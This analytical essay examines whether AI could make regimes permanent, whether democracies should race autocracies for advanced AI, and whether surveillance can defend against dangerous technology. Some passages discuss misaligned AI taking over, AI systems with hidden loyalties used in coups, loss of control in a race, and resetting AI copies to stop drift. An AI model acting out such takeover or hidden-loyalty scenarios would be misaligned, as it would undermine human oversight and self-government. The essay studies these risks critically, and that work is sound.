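Caplan thinks the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their systems had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when reform began. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Mikhail Gorbachev began modest reforms that he could not contain. The Soviet Union might have survived if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for leader in 1985, when it chose Gorbachev.

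New leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut its officials off from the outside world, but it then loses access to foreign ideas and technology, and its neighbours may become strong enough to remove it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, nor would a few totalitarian states that ruled the whole world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*.

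North Korea is a difficult case for this argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, outlasting the Soviet Union, and has twice passed power from father to son, even though South Korea is far richer. Isolation has kept the North poor, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous.

Caplan worried more about inventions that could solve the succession problem than about surveillance, since past totalitarian states were stable without much technology. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose secret sceptics in the party, and life extension might make succession unnecessary. Ordinary dictators might gain little from longer lives, though. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in other ways first.

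Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease and rises to 25% if only one country is left. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5% estimate would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state.

He also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could lead people to accept a world government that later became totalitarian. But he admitted his numbers involved guesswork, and wrote on the economics website Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over this scenario.

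### How AGI could preserve a regime

The inventions Caplan describes would help human rulers choose their successors or outlive them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could replace human successors altogether. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think an institution with such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would have to preserve those values, act on them faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

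Writing preserves only part of what an author thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral question that a new technology raises. An AGI system could discuss a huge range of hypothetical cases with a regime's founders and later answer new questions on their behalf. If scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers, the founders could leave copies of their minds.

Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose that each copy of a bit (a 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of being wrong by the next check, and that errors are independent. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.001%. The regime would also have to keep copies far apart, because one earthquake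 could destroy every copy in a building. The regime's values would then no longer change through imperfect teaching between generations.

Someone must also act on the stored values, and human officials have ambitions and doubts of their own. AI systems might too, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give them the goals their designers intend (the alignment problem). Finnveden and colleagues think a determined regime could probably solve an easier version of this problem. It would need only human-level AI, and if it had no serious competitors, it could run slow and expensive tests.

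Even a loyal AI system might change as it learned about the world. To guard against this, the regime could restart the original version whenever a hard question arose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The regime could also give several copies of that version the same evidence in different orders and check whether they reached the same answer, and it could repeatedly reset its other systems to a tested state. As a last resort, it could ban any philosophy or technology that might unsettle its AI systems. If these methods worked, a ruler's death would no longer change policy, and the army would not stand aside as Iran's did.

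The regime would still face foreign enemies and opponents at home. Finnveden and colleagues assume the regime is a "dominant institution", with uncontested military and economic power and the ability to produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs. No foreign state could defeat it. Its people could not bring it down with a strike, because AI would do all the essential work. New inventions would be unlikely to help a weak group overtake it. It could survive even a disaster that blocked out the sun for years if it had other sources of energy.

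A regime could also assign an AI system to watch every person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $7 trillion, roughly 6% of current output. The regime might not need to watch people so closely, because it might be enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving to settle space.

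Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that AI would carry out a regime's values faithfully than they are of the rest of their argument. They claim only that such an institution is possible, not that anyone will build one, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution they could never change. The same methods could also protect liberal democracy, because an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change its laws by voting.

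MacAskill goes further, arguing that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely to begin this century. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers might also design new people and AI systems to approve of their rule. That regime would not need terror or surveillance, because nobody in it would want to rebel. It could look peaceful and popular even though nobody was free to choose another government.

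### The arithmetic of survival

Small differences in a regime's yearly risk of collapse make a large difference to its chance of surviving for long periods. If the risk is p in every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. A regime with a 1% yearly risk has about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years, while one with a 0.01% risk has about a 90% chance.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
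|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To reach the lower rows, a regime has to remove nearly every source of risk. Suppose a 1% yearly risk consists of 0.4 percentage points from foreign intervention, 0.3 from revolt, 0.2 from succession and 0.1 from social and technical change. If the regime eliminated the first three, it would still have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its total yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

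A government's yearly risk of losing power could decline over time. MacAskill thinks a government could reach "lock-in escape velocity". If it were secure for ten years, it could use them to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in each of these periods. It would then have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of surviving the first seven, which total 1,270 years, and a 17% chance of surviving seventeen, or about 1.3 million years. A government could therefore begin the process before it had technology that could protect it for a thousand years.

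A regime's risk of ending could also increase with age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues. They found that this risk rose over roughly a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. None of those states could copy or reset its officials, so the study is better evidence about how states normally age than about how an AI regime would.

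### If the technology had arrived in 1700

If AGI had appeared in 1700 and governments had used it to make their laws permanent, France would still forbid Protestant worship, and Russian peasants would still be tied to the land. England would still have a powerful Parliament, but one that excluded Catholics and had opened the African slave trade to all English merchants in 1698. No government of the time would have preserved liberal rights for most of the people it ruled.

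The rarity of liberal rights affects which values are likely to become permanent, because powerful groups mostly preserve the values they already have. When few societies protect liberal rights, a group that gains lasting power is unlikely to come from one of them.

Nobody could have built AGI in 1700, or in ancient Rome, which is MacAskill's example. The danger that a society will use AGI to make illiberal values permanent is therefore real only if a society could develop the necessary science and industry without also developing liberal rights. That is more likely if those rights depended on luck, as some historians believe abolition did.

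Moving the date to 1940 makes the example more realistic. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were both industrial powers by then, and many European democracies had collapsed since the First World War. Industrialization did not guarantee liberal rights. The first electronic computers were only a few years away.

The United States tried a small version of lock-in in 1787. Its Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that rule before then. Congress banned the imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. If the founders had left out the date and had a perfectly loyal AI to enforce the rule, later generations might never have been able to change it.

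### Freezing the values of 2026

Few rulers in 1700 thought their laws were deeply wrong, and people in 2026 may also be making serious mistakes they can't recognise. The treatment of farm animals is one possible example. The thought experiment is therefore also an argument against making a liberal society's current values permanent.

Values could become permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of moral progress. If people could choose the values of their children and of new AI systems, they might pass on the opinions of their time. They might also learn to alter their own minds, and social pressure could then lead them to reject unpopular views irreversibly.

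But the argument is weaker against some kinds of permanence than others. Freezing a list of moral judgements is much riskier than protecting the elections and free speech that let people revise it. The people whom the laws of 1700 treated worst had almost no say in them. Liberal democracies now let nearly every adult vote and complain, so they are more likely to discover their mistakes, although animals and future generations can do neither. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except what comes from "a few endorsed sources of change", such as voting or moral reflection.

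Even rules about voting can preserve a mistake. If English politicians had made elections permanent in 1700, they would probably have limited the vote to men with property. Anyone who made elections permanent today would have to decide whether AI systems could ever vote.

Refusing to make anything permanent is also risky, because another group might later lock in something worse. MacAskill points out that people of any political view can reason this way. Fascists and democrats might each want to lock in their own system for fear of the other's.

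### Dominance, drift and rivals

Goldstein and Salib object that no institution has ever been dominant in the sense that Finnveden and colleagues assume. They conclude that how likely lock-in is depends mainly on politics, and on whether such an institution could ever emerge. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to stop anyone from gaining so much control, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why people in a liberal democracy would agree to hand it over.

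World government has only recently become technically feasible, so its absence in the past is weak evidence about the future. A dominant power also might not need anyone's consent. MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development so much that even a small lead could soon become decisive. Caplan thought in 2008 that modern communications made it very unlikely that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to become dominant. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that liberal democracies would not vote for permanent domination. But that offers little protection if the leading country is an autocracy, or if elected leaders no longer need the people who enforce limits on their power.

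They also doubt that fixed values would do as much harm as others fear. Markets can serve selfish people well, so a society that made no moral progress might still become richer and better at giving people what they want. But markets serve those who can take part in them. The eighteenth-century British sugar market worked well for its customers, but the people who grew the sugar were held as property.

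Rulers might also have to bargain with AI agents that have their own goals. Goldstein and Salib suggest that poor AI agents might demand redistribution, as poor people have. That would make it harder for a human ruler to lock in a regime. But Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails, the most likely result is rule by misaligned AI systems.

Values could also stay the same while the institution that serves them decays. Hanson observes that software and legal systems become more tangled and harder to change as they age, and he suspects a world government might decay in a similar way. An AI regime could reload its original values every day and still govern through rules that worked less well each century. It might be able to simplify those rules, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Without rivals, it might survive without simplifying them, as communist rule was very secure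 even when it performed worst.

MacAskill argues that even if powerful rivals kept any one institution from becoming dominant, lock-in could happen if defence became much easier than attack. Each state could then keep its regime indefinitely, so some countries might stay free permanently and others unfree. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them, so this outcome requires a defensive advantage that no later invention could undo. Officials in the unfree countries could still see how people lived elsewhere, which Caplan thinks helped to end totalitarian rule in the past, but this would make no difference if the officials were AI systems that could not lose faith in the regime.

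### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure drift by letting AI systems work for long periods and then comparing their judgments with those of fresh copies on the same cases. Frequent disagreement would be evidence against lasting lock-in. A very low failure rate would be much harder to prove. If nothing fails in n independent years of observation, the upper limit on the yearly failure rate is about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 years of observation without a failure. Thousands of copies running at once could provide those years quickly, but they would not be independent if they shared the same flaw.

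Evidence about whether one institution could become dominant should come sooner. If the leading country's advantage in AI keeps growing and other countries can neither copy its advances nor defend themselves, a dominant institution will become much more plausible. If rivals usually catch up within months, it will matter more whether defence is strong enough to protect several regimes indefinitely.

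Autocracies that replace their officials and soldiers with AI will provide another test. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, policy in those countries should change less when a leader dies than it does in autocracies that still rely on people.

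## Does it matter which kind of government builds the technology first?

If AI could keep a regime in power for centuries, much could depend on which governments get it first. Several prominent figures in American AI argue that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies, above all China. Critics reply that a government that won such a race might not remain democratic.

### Two reasons for democracies to lead

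In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy, since propagandists and secret police could use it too. He therefore proposed that democracies form an "entente" to secure the supply of advanced chips, deny them to rivals, gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that joined them. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won.

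Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) separates two dangers. An autocracy with a large lead in AI could dominate other countries, and any autocracy with advanced AI could make itself almost impossible to overthrow at home.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest account of the first danger in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He points to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could be just as decisive. Billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in less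 than a decade, and might even find ways to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. The comparison is imperfect, because Iraq's army was also badly trained and led, and new weapons still have to be built. But a country would not need a full century's progress to have an overwhelming advantage.

The second danger bears more directly on liberal rights. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Amodei fears that machines would carry out orders that people might refuse. AI could also read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never openly said so. A personal AI assistant with years of information about someone might change that person's opinions far more effectively than any state broadcaster.

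Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he prefers democracy partly because it can correct its mistakes, an argument Goldstein and Salib also make.

Both men also think a lead would make AI itself safer. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, but not a two-month one, the United States could pause for six months to check that its systems were under control. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were about equally advanced, both would find it rational to keep advancing the technology.

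### What a lead would prevent

The two dangers call for different policies. To avoid domination, democracies need to be first, or at least close behind. But being first does not stop an autocracy from entrenching itself later. If an American company built powerful AI in 2028 and a Chinese company built it in 2029, the Chinese government could still use it on its own people. Amodei recognises this, warning that the world could divide into autocratic blocs even if no power could conquer the others.

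A lead would protect people inside autocracies only if democracies used it to withhold the technology from those governments or to pressure them. Amodei wants democracies to do both, and considers a ban on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China perhaps the most important single step. But withholding chips doesn't require building AI quickly, since an American company could slow down without giving China any chips. Speed could even help China if security is poor, because Chinese spies could steal the resulting models. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that American companies were making such theft easy.

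Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* (2026) combines the two policies. It recommends tighter chip controls, faster adoption of AI by democracies, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their systems on the outputs of American ones. It contrasts a world in which democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 with one in which China is close to the frontier.

The danger of domination also depends on whether an autocracy wants to dominate anyone. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, when what matters is whether it is aggressive abroad. The objection is fair, since democracies have rarely fought one another but have started wars against other states, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Still, a government's intentions can change much faster than the military balance, and people who could not defend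 themselves would have to trust every future ruler of the leading country, even if that country were the United States.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument. According to The Decoder, critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The argument needs to be judged on its merits. Amodei does include his own side among the threats in his essay. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party, and puts AI companies lower on the list.

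### A winner that may not stay democratic

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumption behind the race to superintelligence but argues that it is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let the United States overwhelm China's armed forces, it would also let whoever controlled it overwhelm everyone else in the United States. The controller might be a single company, project leader or part of the security services, and the survival of American democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people.

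A race would increase this danger because a government in a hurry would work in secret, with little time for public debate. Katzke and Futerman add two other dangers, that China might attack the project before it was finished and that the builders might lose control of the system. A country would have to avoid all three to win in any useful sense.

They give an example of how a government might reason. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% risk that China will build it, an outcome it considers just as bad. The United States will then choose to build. The example leaves out the danger to democracy at home. Suppose a controlled American system would end democracy with probability x, and that this would be just as bad as the other outcomes. The total risk from building is then 0.1 + 0.9x, which exceeds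 20% once x is above about 11%. On these numbers, someone who wants to race for democracy's sake must be at least 89% confident that American checks and balances would survive winning the race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither built the technology. In their illustration, each scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Neither has a reason to race if it trusts the other to hold back, so they call this a trust dilemma and think that inspections could solve it. But the conclusion depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. A government that valued sole possession at more than 10 would race even against a rival it trusted. The leaders who decide might also gain power at home, and they may not count that as a loss. Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would be unstable, because either side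 could break it and quickly gain a decisive advantage.

The critique applies most strongly to a single secret project that produces a sudden leap in power. If several companies advanced together and AI improved gradually, no small group would have such an advantage over its fellow citizens. But there would also be less reason to race, since a country that was slightly behind could catch up.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher proposes a compromise in which the United States would stay ahead of China while strengthening its own checks and balances. Amodei similarly wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and giving courts or a legal panel the power to switch such weapons off. He would also stop the government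 from buying Americans' data in bulk. But by his own account, Congress can take several years to act, and AI could become enormously powerful in that time.

### People who could refuse

Amodei's domestic proposals address a danger that Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines in more detail. Established democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their fellow soldiers to be loyal too. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would not need the cooperation of people who could refuse.

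Forethought identifies three sources of risk: AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the most capable AI. All three require AI more advanced than the systems of 2025, and all could arise in a democracy.

However, automation need not remove the power to refuse orders. Engineers could train military AI to reject illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. The outcome depends on who decides which orders are illegal. Forethought notes that armed forces currently design their AI to follow instructions and leave legal judgements to human operators, and commanders may be reluctant to change that.

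Its proposed safeguards try to spread control among many people:

- **For companies:** train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, have independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and give several outside institutions access to advanced systems.
- **For governments:** buy military AI from more than one supplier, let no single person command enough of it to seize power, and have the legislature as well as the executive oversee AI companies.

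A race would make several of these safeguards harder to put in place. Governments that fear a rival tend to centralise work and restrict access, but Forethought advises against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A leader might also abolish the safeguards. They would offer more protection if removing them required the consent of several institutions. Powerful people may be more willing to accept such safeguards now, while they don't know who would benefit from a coup.

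### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and repression comes from China in the 2010s, before today's AI models existed. Tucker's claim about surveillance rests on *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

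It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because officials bought it where they expected unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied days when the weather, which officials cannot control, made protests more likely. The same weather led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than elsewhere. Companies that won these contracts also produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, including products for private customers.

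The study measured unrest using news reports, so tighter censorship could account for some of the apparent decline. Areas with more cameras may also have had more police. And a fall in local protests does not show that the technology kept the Communist Party in power. The study is good evidence that existing AI can help an autocracy control its people, but much weaker evidence that it could make an autocracy permanent.

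Other autocracies can buy such tools without inventing them. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* reports that China exports surveillance technology across Asia and beyond. The supplier's export policy may matter more to citizens of a buying country than which country built the technology first.

### Could AI make autocracies less secure?

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that surveillance can weaken the rulers who rely on it. Serious opponents are rare, so even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Its example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. The table extends this example to more accurate systems.

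| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

A government that punishes everyone it flags will make enemies, but if it raises the threshold, it will miss real opponents. Citizens also learn to avoid detection, and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors. During the pandemic, Chinese phones displayed a health code whose colour determined where people could go. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned some bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Such grievances contributed to the protests that preceded the end of China's pandemic controls later that year.

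Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. As the table shows, a hundredfold reduction in errors turns 10,000 false alarms into 100, which a police force could easily investigate. More capable AI could also check each alarm itself. And a ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people may accept many mistakes, especially if they frighten everyone else.

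The Iranian example is mixed evidence. AI cameras failed to make women obey the dress code and did not prevent a nationwide uprising in January 2026. But the regime survived by firing on the crowds, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. It still needed people willing to shoot, so weapons that could replace them would matter much more than better cameras.

Rulers' opponents can use AI too. An online essay in the Journal of Democracy describes tools that help activists detect spyware and check official claims. CEPA's *Part One Watch Out Russia and China AI Is a Threat* notes that social media helped people organise uprisings, but that Russia and China then tightened their control over it. In a discussion published as Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects AI, like social media, to help whichever side uses it better at the time.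 But rulers usually have more money, chips and data than their opponents, so access to AI is unlikely to be equal.

An autocrat's greatest danger may come from inside the regime rather than from the public. In an interview with the Human Rights Foundation, the researcher Steven Feldstein notes that from the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power through coups. Street cameras offer little protection against a disloyal general, but AI soldiers loyal to the autocrat might offer more, unless the general or the engineers controlled them.

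### Authoritarian uses in democracies

AI built in a democracy may still help officials violate rights there. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

| Country | System | Use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety | Reads number plates and tracks cars |
| United Kingdom | Live facial recognition vans | Compare passers-by with police watchlists |
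| Netherlands | Slimme Check | Selected welfare applications in Amsterdam for investigation |
| Israel | Lavender | Identified suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Flags people in Xinjiang, mainly Uyghurs, for police attention |
| Russia | Sfera | Identifies people in the Moscow metro |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, using official documents, technical audits and investigative journalism. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. The features included police use of data governments had collected for other purposes, gaps in regulation, and human reviewers who did not properly check the system's output. When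 many agencies and companies shared a system, it could also be hard to hold any of them responsible.

Six systems, chosen partly because information about them was public, cannot show how common these problems are. Sania and colleagues also compare the systems' design and oversight but not the scale of the harm, which differs greatly between a number-plate reader and a system that helped China detain Uyghurs. Their work shows that having a democratic government does not rule out such uses, but it does not show that the type of government makes no difference. Amsterdam dropped its welfare system after a trial revealed bias, while people in Xinjiang have no comparable way to stop the system used on them.

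Democracies are least accountable to outsiders, who would be the main victims if a country used AI to dominate others. Israel's system, for example, puts Palestinians in Gaza at risk, but they cannot vote in the Israeli elections that could restrain its users.

### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Google does much of its AI research in London. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, and are some months behind the leaders. If powerful AI arrives soon, a private company based in the United States will probably build it first, unless a government takes over the work. The United States is a democracy, but V-Dem no longer classifies it as a liberal democracy.

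American voters have only indirect control over these companies. Amodei cites laws in California, New York and Illinois to support his case that developers should publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He also wants the federal government to require outside tests and have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has a trust to hold it to its mission, but the public does not elect the trustees. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that AI companies increasingly define what future the technology should bring, as states once did, but without formal democratic accountability.

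Chinese companies answer more directly to their government than American companies do, but Chinese voters cannot replace that government. Since 2022, major platforms in China have had to register details of algorithms that could influence public opinion or help people mobilise, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. American companies face courts and journalists that are more independent, but the government has less control over what they build.

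Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that either system can hold AI to account. He argues that autonomous AI acts without being a legal person, so courts cannot judge or punish it as they would a human. This may become a serious problem, but the companies that build and run AI are still legal persons, with offices and data centres that a state can close. China's crackdown on its technology companies in 2020 showed that a determined government can control very large firms. It is unclear whether an elected government could do so without gaining too much power itself.

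### The atomic bomb as a test

The atomic bomb offers some evidence on whether the form of government that first builds a weapon predicts how it will be used. The American project began largely because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near success, but the work continued. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. It remains the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war. A democracy can therefore start a weapons project for defensive reasons and use the weapon for another purpose.

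The project also supports Katzke and Futerman's warning about secrecy. The government spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, but told only a few members of Congress what the money was for. Harry Truman led a Senate investigation into military spending but agreed not to examine the project. He learned what it was building only after he became president in April 1945. Despite the secrecy, spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the project's designs to the Soviet Union.

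Even so, American democracy survived. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and elections continued. But some of the concentration of power has lasted. An American president can still order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress or anyone else.

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In that time, the United States did not use its bombs to force Soviet troops out of eastern Europe. This may be evidence of democratic restraint, and many people would have been far more afraid of Hitler or Stalin with the same monopoly. But the United States had few bombs in the first years and could not be sure of winning a war with them. No autocracy has had a nuclear monopoly, so there is nothing to compare this with.

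Aschenbrenner treats the later spread of nuclear controls as a model. He says the United States used its lead to offer other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. The chronology fits this account poorly. In 1946, when the American lead was greatest, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when each could destroy the other. Cooperation between rivals contributed at least as much to the treaty as American dominance did.

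For two other weapons, the first builder's form of government did not reliably predict who would suffer or who would use the technology later. Hiram Maxim developed his machine gun in Britain in the 1880s, and British-led forces used it in colonial wars against people who had no vote in Britain. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, they killed about 10,000 people or more and lost fewer than 50. Nazi Germany built the first long-range ballistic missile, but after 1945 both the United States and the Soviet Union recruited its engineers and copied its designs.

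The bomb is an especially poor guide to repression, because governments can't use it for everyday policing. The internet is a better comparison. The American military funded its forerunner in the 1960s, but these democratic origins did little to protect Chinese users, whose government later built the world's most elaborate system of online censorship on the same technology. The historical evidence therefore somewhat supports the claim that a democratic lead reduces the danger of conquest, but there is very little support for the claim that it would prevent repression elsewhere.

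### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The size of the leader's advantage matters most. If Chinese companies remain only months behind and neither country gains a decisive military advantage, it will matter less who was first and more what each government does with similar technology. If the gap grows to several years, the kind of government that leads could affect everyone.

Historians could test more systematically whether a technology's uses depend on the kind of state that built it first. They could list the major military and surveillance technologies of the past two centuries, record which kind of state developed each one, and check which states used it against foreigners or their own citizens in the twenty years after it was developed. If technologies from democracies did less harm even after they spread, the first builder's regime would matter more than the examples of the bomb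 and the internet suggest.

The best test of the danger to democracy at home will come when safeguards conflict with the race. Suppose an American president says that a surveillance or weapons programme is essential for staying ahead of China, and a court or Congress orders the government to stop it. If the government obeys, and keeps obeying in later cases, a democratic lead will look much safer. If the safeguards give way each time because of fear of China, Katzke and Futerman will have been right about the harm that winning the race does to democracy at home.

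## Can dangerous technology be governed without giving up liberties?

A government might override its own courts out of fear of a weapon that almost anyone could make, as well as out of fear of a rival. Such a weapon would frighten voters as well as officials, and many people might gladly give up some rights to stop it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a general defence against such weapons would require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. If he is right, liberal rights could be fragile even in countries whose rulers don't want to take them away.

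### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than caution.

His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government might ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why and work out the reason. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would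 hide them. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

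He distinguishes several ways this could happen:

| Danger | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people can cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops virtually every attempt |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | A surprise attack that could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons | Global governance that can bind states |
| Many people gain by doing slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real problem | Global governance, with penalties for polluters |
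| Nobody realises how dangerous a technology is | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution by everyone who has the technology |

Only the first danger clearly calls for watching everyone. Stronger control at home might even make wars between states worse, since modern governments have fought them by using their power to tax, conscript and persuade their people.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help surprisingly little. Suppose devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one attacker to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. The range spans four factors of ten and a halving covers about 0.3 of one, so the chance is 0.3/4, or about 7.5%. Bostrom puts the reduction in risk at 5 or 10%.

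He therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then send police or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He calls the hypothesis a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger the reason. He gives no overall verdict and does not say that governments should build this system now. He also warns that a world government could fall under a harmful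 ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative.

In practice, he suggests starting with narrower measures. Laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own machines. Governments and funders could also slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, he would find it unacceptable for any state to refuse to control its citizens closely enough to prevent one, even if its constitution protected privacy. Because a warning might come only hours or days before an attack, the system of control might have to exist before anyone invented the weapon.

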